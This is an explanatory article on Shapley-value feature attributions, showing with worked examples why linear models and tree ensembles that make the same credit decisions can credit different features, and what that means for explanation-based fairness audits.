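# Why models of different classes can make the same prediction and credit different features, and what this means for audits based on explanations

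## Models, feature attributions and audits that rely on them

Banks, courts and hospitals use statistical models to make predictions about people, such as the chance that a borrower will default on a loan. The facts about a person that a model uses are its *features*. Because the arithmetic inside a modern model is hard to follow, analysts often attach a *feature attribution* to a prediction, which is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the model's output among them. Two models can make the same prediction about a person but have different attributions, and the difference matters wherever someone reads the attribution as the reason for the decision.

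Suppose a bank scores a loan applicant with two models, a logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees. Both scores fall on the wrong side of the bank's cut-off, so the bank would refuse the loan under either model. The logistic regression's largest attribution is to the share of available card credit that the applicant has used, while the tree ensemble's is to a risk score from an outside agency. The applicant has reason to care which one the bank reports, because they can plan to pay down a card, but being told to improve an outside score gives them little to act on. The choice also matters to an auditor looking for discrimination. The outside score may be a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and the auditor will examine the refusal more closely if that score has the largest attribution. In many places, the law also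 requires the bank to give the applicant reasons.

### From features to a decision

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. The sum $z$ is the *log-odds* of default, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts $z$ to a probability of default, and the bank refuses everyone whose probability exceeds some threshold. If the weight on missed payments is 0.5, one more missed payment adds 0.5 to any applicant's log-odds, whatever their income or age.

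A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant missed a payment last year and, if so, whether their card balances exceed half the limit. Each path of answers ends in a leaf, and the leaf's score is the share of past borrowers with the same answers who defaulted. A question asked on one branch need not appear on another, so card balances may count heavily for people who have missed a payment and not at all for the rest. People find single trees easy to read and readily take them as statements about the world. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recalled showing Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One question in the tree separated District N from the other districts, and on the way out one judge told another that this confirmed an old suspicion about the people there.

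A random forest combines many trees, often a hundred or more. Each tree is trained on a slightly altered version of the data, and the feature for each of its questions comes from a random handful. The forest takes a vote of the trees or averages their scores. On a set of 5,000 test images of letters, Breiman's single tree misclassified 12.4% and the forest 3.4%. However, nobody can follow a hundred trees at once.

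Boosting instead builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model's output is the sum of the leaf values from all the trees. In XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used boosting programs, that sum is a log-odds, as in logistic regression. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, called tree-based models the most popular non-linear models. On their three medical datasets, boosted trees predicted better than both linear models and neural networks.

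A *model class* is the family of functions that a learning method can produce. Linear models and tree ensembles are different model classes. No choice of weights will make card balances affect a logistic regression's prediction only for people with missed payments, unless an analyst adds a feature that combines the two.

### Dividing a score among the features

With a linear model one can read something like an attribution off the weights. A forest offers no such list, and analysts have borrowed a rule from game theory instead. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To pay each employee fairly, work out how much the profit rises when that person joins each possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average. This average is the employee's *Shapley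 value*. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. So if the features are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in output when feature $i$ is revealed, averaged over every order.

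Two features are enough to see it work. Let a model estimate the chance of default as follows.

| Missed a payment | High card balance | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% |
| yes | no | 20% |
| no | yes | 14% |
| yes | yes | 50% |

The applicant has both problems and scores 50%. The comparison is a borrower with neither, who scores 10%. The attribution has to divide the 40-point difference between the two problems.

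Revealing the missed payment first raises the estimate by 10 points, from 10 to 20, and revealing the card balance then raises it by 30, from 20 to 50. In the opposite order, the balance adds 4 points and the missed payment adds 36. Averaging over the two orders gives the missed payment (10 + 36)/2 = 23 points and the balance (30 + 4)/2 = 17, which add up to the total increase of 40. The order matters because the model contains an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of a missed payment depends on the card balance. Without interactions, each feature would add the same number of points in every order.

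Lundberg and Lee (2017) used this rule as the basis for SHAP, a family of methods that is now the most widely used way to compute such attributions. Their main theorem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* is that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output, and absent features must get none. The third condition, consistency, is that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

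That result shows that there is one correct division for a given function $v$, but $v$ depends on both the model and what the analyst means by a feature being "unknown".

### What the user has to choose

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so attribution methods fill in values from *background data*, a set of reference cases. The choice of reference cases can change which feature gets the most credit. In the example above, the reference was a borrower with a clean record. Suppose the reference is instead a borrower who has missed a payment but keeps a low balance, for whom the model predicts 20%. Revealing the applicant's missed payment then doesn't change the prediction, because the reference borrower has missed one too, so the missed payment gets 0 points and the card balance gets all 30. If the background data contain the two reference borrowers in equal numbers, the attributions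 average 11.5 points for the missed payment and 23.5 for the balance. With either change to the background data, the balance replaces the missed payment as the main reason, although the model and the applicant are the same.

Even the way a feature is coded can change its attribution. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as features, and they set unknown features to zero. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if zero stands for male and −10 if zero stands for female, although the two models are equivalent.

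When features are correlated, attributions also depend on how the stand-ins are chosen. A *marginal attribution* draws them from the background data regardless of the known features, which can produce combinations that no real person has, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of credit history. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that such implausible cases can make attributions misleading. A *conditional attribution* fills in values that are likely given the known ones. This avoids impossible combinations, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it also spreads credit to features that the model does not use if they correlate with ones it does. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional expectations but suggested the marginal calculation as an approximation, because conditional expectations are hard to estimate. Both versions are now in common use.

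The user also chooses which model output to divide among the features. In the example, the 23 and 17 points are shares of a probability. Dividing the log-odds instead gives about 1.31 and 0.88. If the bank refuses anyone whose predicted probability is above 40% and the analyst explains only that label, each feature gets exactly one half, because neither problem alone leads to refusal but both together do. The attribution then no longer ranks the features. According to SHAP's documentation, its method for trees by default explains log-odds for an XGBoost classifier and probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest. Anyone who compares the two without changing the settings is comparing numbers in different units.

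Shapley values for a model with 23 features involve about 8.4 million subsets of features. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a way to compute exact values for trees without visiting every subset. For an arbitrary model, the values are usually estimated by sampling, which adds some noise. With 23 features, SHAP's general-purpose method takes 2,094 samples per prediction by default, and since version 0.47 it also limits each explanation to ten features by default. That limit probably gets less attention than it should from people who compare full rankings.

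### Audits of outcomes and audits of explanations

An outcome-based audit uses only a model's decisions and the group memberships of the people they affect. The best-known test is *demographic parity*, which requires the predictions to have the same distribution in each group, for instance that men and women get loans at the same rate.

In an explanation-based audit, the auditor receives an explanation with each decision and uses these explanations to draw conclusions about the model. In *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), the model's owner keeps the model secret. The auditor submits cases one by one, gets back a label and an explanation for each, and finally says whether a given feature, such as a postcode that may stand in for race, can ever change the decision.

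An auditor who sees only the model's decisions can submit pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode, looking for a pair that gets different decisions. Explanations can greatly shorten this search. If the model is linear and each explanation is the nearest case that would get the opposite decision, the line from the applicant to that case runs parallel to the model's weights. The weight on postcode is therefore zero if the two have the same postcode, and one query is enough to check. But this shortcut depends on knowing the model class. For a decision tree that returns the path of questions behind each decision, the number of queries needed can in the worst case grow with the size of the tree.

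Audits based on Shapley values use statistical tests. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) train a second model to predict a person's group from the attributions alone. If it does better than chance, they conclude that the first model treats the groups unequally. This standard is stricter than demographic parity. Attributions add up to the prediction (apart from a constant), so if they contain no information about the group, neither does the prediction. But the prediction can contain no information about the group even when the attributions do. In one of their examples, the score is the sum of two features. Members of one group tend to be low on the first and high on the second, and the other group has the reverse pattern. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so an outcome test finds no difference. But with background data drawn equally from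 both groups, the first feature lowers scores by 2 on average in one group and raises them by 2 in the other.

The audit doesn't settle whether that difference is unfair, and one could argue that it arises simply because people qualify in different ways. But the audit does detect something that can't be seen from outcomes alone, and auditors have taken up the idea. For example, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses SHAP to audit large language models that predict loan repayment, and treats a mismatch between a model's stated reasons and the SHAP attributions as a warning sign.

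All of this assumes that the explanations are honest. Yadav and colleagues make that assumption for their main results, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) concludes that an auditor who sees only individual decisions and explanations often cannot verify the explanations. A separate problem is that two models' explanations can disagree even when everyone is honest.

### Many good models

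Breiman raised that problem in 2001, before any of these methods existed. Most statisticians at the time fitted one model, checked that it fitted and read its coefficients as facts about nature. Breiman objected that many models usually fit about equally well, and named this the Rashomon Effect after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five for a linear regression. Breiman printed three such equations with errors within 1% of one another. They use fourteen different variables, only one of which appears in more than one equation. Removing 2 or 3% of the training data could also produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error.

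Later researchers defined the *Rashomon set* as all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared models on credit data from the scoring company FICO, where boosted trees were right in 72.3% of cases and logistic regression in 73.1%. Scrambling the outside risk score raised the error measure by 18% for the boosted trees and 2% for the logistic regression. Scrambling the share of card credit in use raised it by 3% for the trees and 23% for the regression. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied linear models on the COMPAS data, which are records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida. Switching to a model 1% less accurate than the best could change the prediction for over 17% of people, and 44% had a prediction that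 depended on the choice among such models. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, distinguish such conflicting predictions from cases in which equally accurate models reach their predictions in different ways. They cite two credit models that make the same prediction on every data point, although the explanation for one rests on gender and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments.

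Two models can each be right about 73% of applicants yet disagree about who should get a loan, so it is not very surprising if they also credit different features. The harder case is the applicant described at the beginning, whom both models turn down. Auditors who read the attributions of a single model tend to assume that any other model with the same predictions would credit much the same features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tests this assumption.

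## What it means for two models to make the same prediction

Thackshanaramana treats two models as equivalent if they give the same yes-or-no label to every case in a dataset. People also use "the same prediction" for weaker and stronger kinds of agreement, and only the stronger kinds guarantee that the attributions match. The table lists five kinds of agreement, from weak to strong. A *score* is the number a model outputs, such as a probability or a log-odds, and a *label* is the yes or no from comparing the score with a threshold.

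| What the two models share | Must marginal attributions match? | Must conditional attributions match? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | No | No |
| Label agreement on one case | No | No |
| Label agreement on a whole dataset | No | No |
| Score agreement on all cases that can occur in the data | No | Yes |
| Functional equality: the same score on every possible input | Yes | Yes |

These answers assume that the analyst computes exact Shapley values, explains the scores of both models and uses the same background data for both.

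### Equal accuracy and agreement on one case

Suppose a lender knows two yes-or-no facts about each applicant, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each equals 1 for half of the applicants, and the two are independent. Applicants with both equal to 1 always repay, those with both equal to 0 always default, and half of those with exactly one equal to 1 repay. One model predicts repayment with $x_1$, and another with $x_2$. Each is correct for 75% of applicants, but their predictions differ for half of them. Marginal attribution assigns zero to any feature a model ignores, so the explanations of these two equally accurate models never credit the same feature.

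The same pair shows that two models can agree on a single case and still credit different features. For an applicant with both facts, the models give the same label and the same score, 1, and each has an average score of 0.5. Attributions add up to the score minus the average score, so they total 0.5 for each model. The first model's attributions are 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, and the second model's are the reverse.

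Two models can make the same prediction for an applicant and credit different features because an attribution also depends on the model's outputs in all the cases where other values replace some of the applicant's. Those outputs can all differ between the two models even when the prediction for the applicant is the same.

### Agreement on every label

Getting two models to agree on every label in a dataset is much harder, but their attributions can still differ, even when the dataset contains every possible input.

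Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ again be independent, each equal to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Model A outputs the product $x_1x_2$ and gives a yes when the output is 1, which happens only when both features are 1. Model B is linear and gives a yes when its score, $3x_1+x_2-3.5$, is above zero. The scores are 0.5 for (1,1), −0.5 for (1,0), −2.5 for (0,1) and −3.5 for (0,0). So B also gives a yes only at (1,1), and the two models' labels agree on all four possible inputs.

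Model A's average output is 0.25. For the applicant at (1,1), revealing $x_1$ raises the expected output to 0.5, since $x_2$ is 1 half the time, and revealing $x_2$ then raises it to 1. Each feature therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of 0.375. Model B has no interaction, so the order doesn't matter. Revealing $x_1$ replaces its average value of 0.5 with 1 and adds $3\times0.5=1.5$ to the score, and revealing $x_2$ adds 0.5. The same calculation for the other inputs gives the following.

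| Input ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Label under both models | Attributions for A ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Attributions for B ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | yes | 0.375, 0.375 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | no | 0.125, −0.375 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | no | −0.375, 0.125 | −1.5, 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | no | −0.125, −0.125 | −1.5, −0.5 |

The two models' scores are in different units, so only the order and signs of the attributions are comparable. At (1,1), the features tie in model A, while in model B $x_1$ gets three times as much as $x_2$. At (1,0), where both models refuse, $x_2$ has the larger attribution in model A and $x_1$ has the larger one in model B. Changing the units does not remove the difference. If B is a logistic regression and the analyst converts its score to a probability, the attributions at (1,1) become about 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.10 for $x_2$.

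The disagreement disappears if the analyst explains B's label instead of its score. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, B's label equals $x_1x_2$, so each feature gets an attribution of 0.375, as in model A. The attributions differ only because model A gives (1,0) and (0,1) the same score, while model B scores (1,0) just below the cutoff for yes and (0,1) far below it.

However, explaining labels does not always solve the problem. It discards how close a refused applicant came to approval, which the applicant often wants to know. For marginal attributions, it also works only if the two models give the same label to every input used in the calculation. Some of those inputs combine values that no real applicant has, so a dataset of real applicants cannot show whether the models agree on them.

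### Agreement on every score in the data

Now suppose that two models give the same score, and not just the same label, to every case that can occur. Whether their attributions must match then depends on how the analyst fills in the unknown features. Write $f$ for the model, $X$ for a random case from the population, $x_S$ for the applicant's values on the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features of the random case. The marginal and conditional versions of $v$ are

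$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

The marginal average includes everyone in the population, while the conditional average includes only people who share the applicant's known values. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". The two are equal if the features are independent, which is why one calculation was enough in the examples so far. Otherwise they can differ widely, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the choice between them "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley attribution.

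If two models give the same score to every case that can occur, their conditional attributions are equal. The average $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ runs only over these cases, so it is the same for both models for every $S$, and the Shapley formula uses only these averages. Likewise, if two models give the same label to every case that can occur, their conditional attributions are equal when the analyst explains the label.

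The argument fails for marginal attributions because the average can include cases that never occur. Suppose a lender receives the same record of missed payments from two agencies, so that $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in the data, and both equal 1 for half the applicants. Three models that output $x_1$, $x_2$ and the average of the two give the same score to every real applicant. For an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the attributions are as follows.

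| Model | Marginal ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Conditional ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

To compute the marginal attributions, the analyst keeps $x_1=1$ and draws $x_2$ from the background data, which gives the input (1,0) half the time. No applicant has those values, and the three models output 1, 0 and 0.5 for them. The marginal attributions differ only because of these outputs. In the conditional calculation, the value of $x_1$ determines $x_2$ and vice versa, so whichever feature comes first is credited with the whole increase from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25 in all three models.

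The drawback of the uniform answer, as mentioned earlier, is that it credits unused features. Here $x_2$ gets half of the credit even in the model that outputs $x_1$. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this case to argue for marginal attribution, although other researchers prefer conditional attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect with real data when they fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The model used only three of the features, but the other seven also received non-zero conditional attributions.

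The marginal attributions can also be arbitrarily far apart. For any $k$, the model $(1+k)x_1-kx_2$ equals $x_1$ when the two features are equal, so it gives every real applicant the same score as the three models above. Its marginal attributions at (1,1) are $(1+k)/2$ and $-k/2$. With $k=10$, these are 5.5 and −5, even though the model's score on real applicants is always 0 or 1.

Features in real datasets are seldom exact copies, but strong correlation has much the same effect. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) considers two features that are each the sum of one shared quantity and a little independent noise, plus a third, unrelated feature. The models have the form $(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and all of them give nearly the same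 score to nearly everyone. Because every feature has mean zero, the marginal attributions to the first two are exactly $(1+\alpha)x_1$ and $(1-\alpha)x_2$. These are nearly equal when $\alpha$ is 0, but the second is zero when $\alpha$ is 1. The conditional attributions are close to $x_1$ and $x_2$ for every $\alpha$.

Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that the conditional attributions of any two models differ by no more than their scores do, in root-mean-square terms over the data. No such bound exists for marginal attributions if the features depend on one another strongly enough. The researchers, who worked at the credit card company Discover Financial Services, point out that this creates a practical difficulty for firms that retrain their models from time to time, because a new version can give almost the same scores as the old one but have quite different marginal attributions.

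In practice, conditional averages are hard to estimate, which weakens the guarantee for conditional attributions. As *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, the analyst needs a further model of how the features relate to one another. The most direct alternative is to average over the people in the data who have exactly the applicant's known values, but with a continuous feature such as income, the applicant may be the only such person. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every one of the applicant's values is unique in the data, whichever feature comes first identifies the applicant and gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature an equal share, regardless of the model. Any two models would seem to agree perfectly about the ranking, but the agreement would reveal nothing about either model. Averaging over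 people with similar values avoids this, but the attributions then depend on what counts as similar. The proof that conditional attributions match therefore assumes exact averages, or at least the same estimate of them for both models.

### The same score on every possible input

Functional equality is the only kind of agreement in the table that guarantees matching marginal attributions. If two models give the same output on every possible input, they give the same output on every filled-in case, including those that combine values from different people. Each $v(S)$ is then the same for both models, and so are the attributions. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove this for Shapley values and several related methods, and call it *weak implementation invariance*. Conditional attributions match even if the models agree only on the data,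 a stronger guarantee that they call *strong implementation invariance*.

Both explanations need to use the same background data, because changing that data can change the top feature even for a single model. Two teams can easily break this condition by accident if they train their models on different samples and each uses its own training data as the background.

The proof does not depend on model class. A decision tree with four leaves can output −3.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for the four inputs of model B. The tree is then functionally equal to that linear model and has the same marginal attributions, 1.5 and 0.5. A model's class can affect its exact marginal attributions only through the function it computes. In practice, though, models of different classes seldom compute exactly the same function. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps as income rises, while a linear model's output changes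 smoothly, so the two cannot be equal at every income unless both ignore income.

Near equality is more realistic, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose that the scores of two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any input. Then each $v(S)$ differs between the models by at most $\varepsilon$, and each difference $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ by at most $2\varepsilon$. An attribution is a weighted average of such differences, so it also differs by at most $2\varepsilon$. Lin and colleagues prove that the distance between the two models' full lists of $d$ attributions (the square root of the summed squared differences) is at most $2\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$. The same limits apply to conditional attributions, but $\varepsilon$ only needs to bound the difference in scores on inputs that can occur.

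A similar argument applies to rankings. The gap between two features' attributions is a weighted average of terms of the form $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})$, so it too changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. If two credit models never differ by more than one percentage point in the predicted chance of default, two features whose attributions are more than two points apart in one model must have the same order in the other. Features with closer attributions can be in a different order in the other model. A model with dozens of minor features may have many attributions that close together, so even two models that are almost the same function can have a low rank correlation over the full list of features.

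These limits describe the worst case, and the actual differences are usually smaller. Two models that agree closely on real cases but not elsewhere can still have similar marginal attributions. Lin and colleagues show that how much $v(S)$ can differ between the models depends on how often the filled-in cases fall in the region where the models agree. When features are weakly correlated, most filled-in cases look like real people, so the models' behaviour elsewhere has little influence, though it can have a large influence when features are strongly correlated. They also found, using synthetic data and logistic regressions that nearly agreed on it, that conditional attributions changed less from one model to another than marginal ones did.

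### Trees that compute the same function

TreeSHAP, SHAP's widely used method for trees, can give different attributions even to models that are functionally equal. Its interventional version computes marginal attributions from background data. Its path-dependent version needs no background data, because it uses counts stored in the tree of how many training cases took each branch. To find the expected output when some features are unknown, it works down the tree, taking the applicant's branch when a question concerns a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights them by the shares of training cases that went each way.

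In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) use an example with two correlated features to show what can go wrong. The output depends only on whether each feature is low or high. The table gives the share of the population and the output for each combination.

| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ low | 33% of cases, output 2.03 | 27% of cases, output 1 |
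| $x_1$ high | 1% of cases, output 2.03 | 39% of cases, output 2 |

Two trees compute this function. One splits on $x_2$ first, then on $x_1$ only if $x_2$ is high. The other splits on $x_1$ first, then on $x_2$ in both branches. For a case with low $x_1$ and high $x_2$, both trees output 1, compared with an average output of 1.74. The parameters in the paper give these attributions.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
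|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that begins with $x_2$ | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that begins with $x_1$ | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

For 27% of all cases, the feature that lowers the output most is $x_1$ in one tree and $x_2$ in the other. This happens because the path-dependent method computes different expected outputs for the two trees when only one feature is known. Where only $x_2$ is known and it is high, the tree that begins with $x_2$ splits on $x_1$ after $x_2$, so the stored counts at that split cover only cases with high $x_2$. Of these, 41% have low $x_1$, and the expected output is the conditional average, 1.59. In the tree that begins with $x_1$, the counts cover the whole population, of which 60% have low $x_1$, and the expected output is the marginal average, 1.40. When only $x_1$ is known, the tree that begins with $x_1$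 gives the conditional average and the other gives the marginal one. The path-dependent method therefore mixes marginal and conditional averages, and the order of the splits determines which feature gets which.

Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two trees are almost equally good by the usual measures for choosing questions in a tree. A small change in the training data could therefore turn one into the other, so both trees matter even though training picks only the better one. More data would not help either. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that path-dependent values can stay wrong as estimates of marginal attributions however large the sample is. The problem vanishes if the features are independent, because the shares are then the same on every branch and the method gives marginal attributions.

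Users may not notice which version they are using. In the original software, Lundberg and colleagues made the path-dependent version, which uses the tree's own branches, the default. In an older edition of the SHAP documentation, the interventional version is the default only if the user supplies background data. In the current edition, the default is a setting called "auto". According to Liu and colleagues, XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version. A logistic regression has no branches, so an analyst who compares it with a tree ensemble must explain it with another method, which may define $v$ differently. Thackshanaramana, for example, used TreeSHAP for the tree models and SHAP's general-purpose sampling method, with 1,000 samples, for logistic regression.

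### Where a disagreement can come from

When two models give a person the same label but have different attributions, at least one of four causes must be present. The first two, different scores and different behaviour outside the data, are real differences between the models. The other two, the internal structure of a tree and the settings or sampling noise, can produce a disagreement even between two copies of the same function. If all four are absent, the proof for functional equality applies to every input in the calculation, so the attributions must match.

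- The models have different scores behind their labels, either for the person in question or for other real cases that enter the averages. Comparing the scores across the background data will show this, and comparing the labels may not.
- The models agree on real cases but not on inputs outside the data, such as combinations of one person's income with another's debts. This affects marginal attributions but not exact conditional ones. An analyst can check for it by running both models on the filled-in cases and comparing the outputs.
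- The attribution method uses the internal structure of a model, as path-dependent TreeSHAP does. Recomputing the attributions with the interventional version, and the same background data for both models, removes this cause.
- The analyst used different settings for the two models, such as different background data or output units, or estimated the attributions from too few samples. Running the same method twice on one model, with a new random sample each time, shows how much of the disagreement could be noise.

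## How the class of a model shapes the features it credits

Linear models and tree ensembles seldom compute the same function, and some of the differences are predictable. Tree ensembles can represent interactions, thresholds and curves, which linear models cannot. When features are correlated, many functions fit the data about equally well, and the training method determines which one the analyst gets. Any of these factors can change which feature is credited most, even for a person who gets the same decision from both models.

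### How credit depends on the function

The output of a linear model is a constant $b$ plus the sum of $w_kx_k$ over all features, where $w_k$ is the weight on feature $k$. In a marginal attribution, each unknown feature contributes on average its weight times its mean $\mu_k$ in the background data:

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{k\in S}w_kx_k+\sum_{k\notin S}w_k\mu_k$$

Revealing feature $j$ replaces $w_j\mu_j$ with $w_jx_j$ and changes nothing else. The increase is the same in every order, so the attribution is simply

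$$\phi_j=w_j(x_j-\mu_j).$$

In a logistic regression, everyone with the same income gets the same attribution for income, whatever their debts, when the attributions explain the log-odds rather than the probability. Thackshanaramana derives the formula for these attributions from conditional averages, but that derivation works only if the features are independent. Otherwise the known features change the expected values of the unknown ones.

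For other models, it helps to break the output into parts. Any function can be written as a constant, plus a term for each feature on its own, plus a term for each pair, each group of three and so on. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that for independent features the Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in it:

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{u\ni i}\frac{f_u(x)}{|u|}$$

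Here $u$ runs over all groups of features that include $i$, $f_u$ is the term for that group, and $|u|$ is the number of features in it. In the loan example, the two problems had separate effects of 10 and 4 points, and their combination added another 26. Each problem gets half of that, 13 points, so the attributions are 23 and 17. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for marginal attributions with any background data, correlated or not. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) notes that for conditional attributions the features still have to be independent.

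A linear model has only the constant and the one-feature terms, and each of those has to be a straight line.

### Interactions

Suppose that the true score is

$$f=x_1+x_2+1.5x_3+2x_1x_2,$$

where the three features are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The best linear fit (here and below, the one with the smallest average squared error) is $x_1+x_2+1.5x_3$. It misses the product completely, because whatever the value of any one feature, the product is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. More data would not help.

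At (1,1,1), a model that has learned $f$ outputs 5.5. The product contributes 2, split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the attributions are 2, 2 and 1.5. The linear model outputs 3.5, with attributions of 1, 1 and 1.5. Both scores are positive, but $x_3$ has the smallest attribution in one model and the largest in the other.

With a cut-off of zero, the two models give the same label to five of the eight possible inputs:

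| Input ($x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$) | Scores (true, linear) | Attributions, true function | Attributions, linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5.5, 3.5 | 2, 2, 1.5 | 1, 1, 1.5 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 2, −1.5 | 1, 1, −1.5 |
| 1, −1, −1 | −3.5, −1.5 | 0, −2, −1.5 | 1, −1, −1.5 |
| −1, 1, −1 | −3.5, −1.5 | −2, 0, −1.5 | −1, 1, −1.5 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1.5, −3.5 | 0, 0, −1.5 | −1, −1, −1.5 |

In the linear model, $x_3$ has the largest attribution by size in all five rows, but in the true function it has the largest only in the last row.

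An interaction can also keep a linear model from using a feature at all. Laberge and colleagues use a toy model in which one feature only decides which of two others counts. With the features renumbered, the output is $x_1$ if $x_3$ is at least zero, and $x_2$ otherwise. All three are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best linear fit is $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which gives $x_3$ no credit for any input. At $x_1=0.8$, $x_2=-0.4$ and $x_3=0.5$, the true function gives 0.8 and the linear model 0.2, so both scores are positive. The true function's attributions are 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3, which puts $x_3$ second, while the linear model's are 0.4, −0.2 and 0. An auditor worried about $x_3$ as a proxy could correctly conclude from the linear model's explanations that it does not use $x_3$, but would be wrong to assume the same of a tree ensemble just because it makes the same decision.

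Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a fourth feature makes the linear model in the first example match $f$ exactly. But if the software treats the product as a separate feature, the attributions at (1,1,1) become 1, 1, 1.5 and 2. The top reason is then the product, and someone still has to decide how to explain this combination of two features to the applicant.

### Thresholds and curves

Linear models and tree ensembles can credit different features even when the features don't interact. Let the true score be $\text{sign}(x_1)+1.2x_2$, where $\text{sign}(x_1)$ is 1 for positive values and −1 for negative ones, and the features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best line through the step has a slope of 1.5, which is the average of $x_1\,\text{sign}(x_1)$ (1/2) divided by the average of $x_1^2$ (1/3). The best linear fit to the score is therefore $1.5x_1+1.2x_2$.

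For a person with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=0.6$, the true function attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 0.72 to $x_2$, while the linear model attributes 0.15 and 0.72. Both scores are positive, but the top feature is $x_1$ for the true function and $x_2$ for the linear model. They differ because this person is just past the threshold on $x_1$, where the step gives $x_1$ full credit and the line gives it almost none. With a cut-off of zero, the two functions give the same label to about 84% of people, and the top feature differs for about 19% of those.

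A tree can represent the step with a single split and approximate the sloping part with a series of smaller steps. A boosted ensemble of trees with one split each can still come very close to this score, even though it has no interactions because each tree depends on only one feature.

When the true relationship is smooth, the tree may get the shape wrong. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) points out that trees need a lot of data to learn smooth or additive functions, because they build them out of local steps. These steps can show up in the attributions. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), a single decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network classified simulated cases. The explanations for all three models formed the same four main clusters, but only the single tree's explanations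 also broke up into many small ones. Ensembles smooth out much of this by averaging or adding up many trees.

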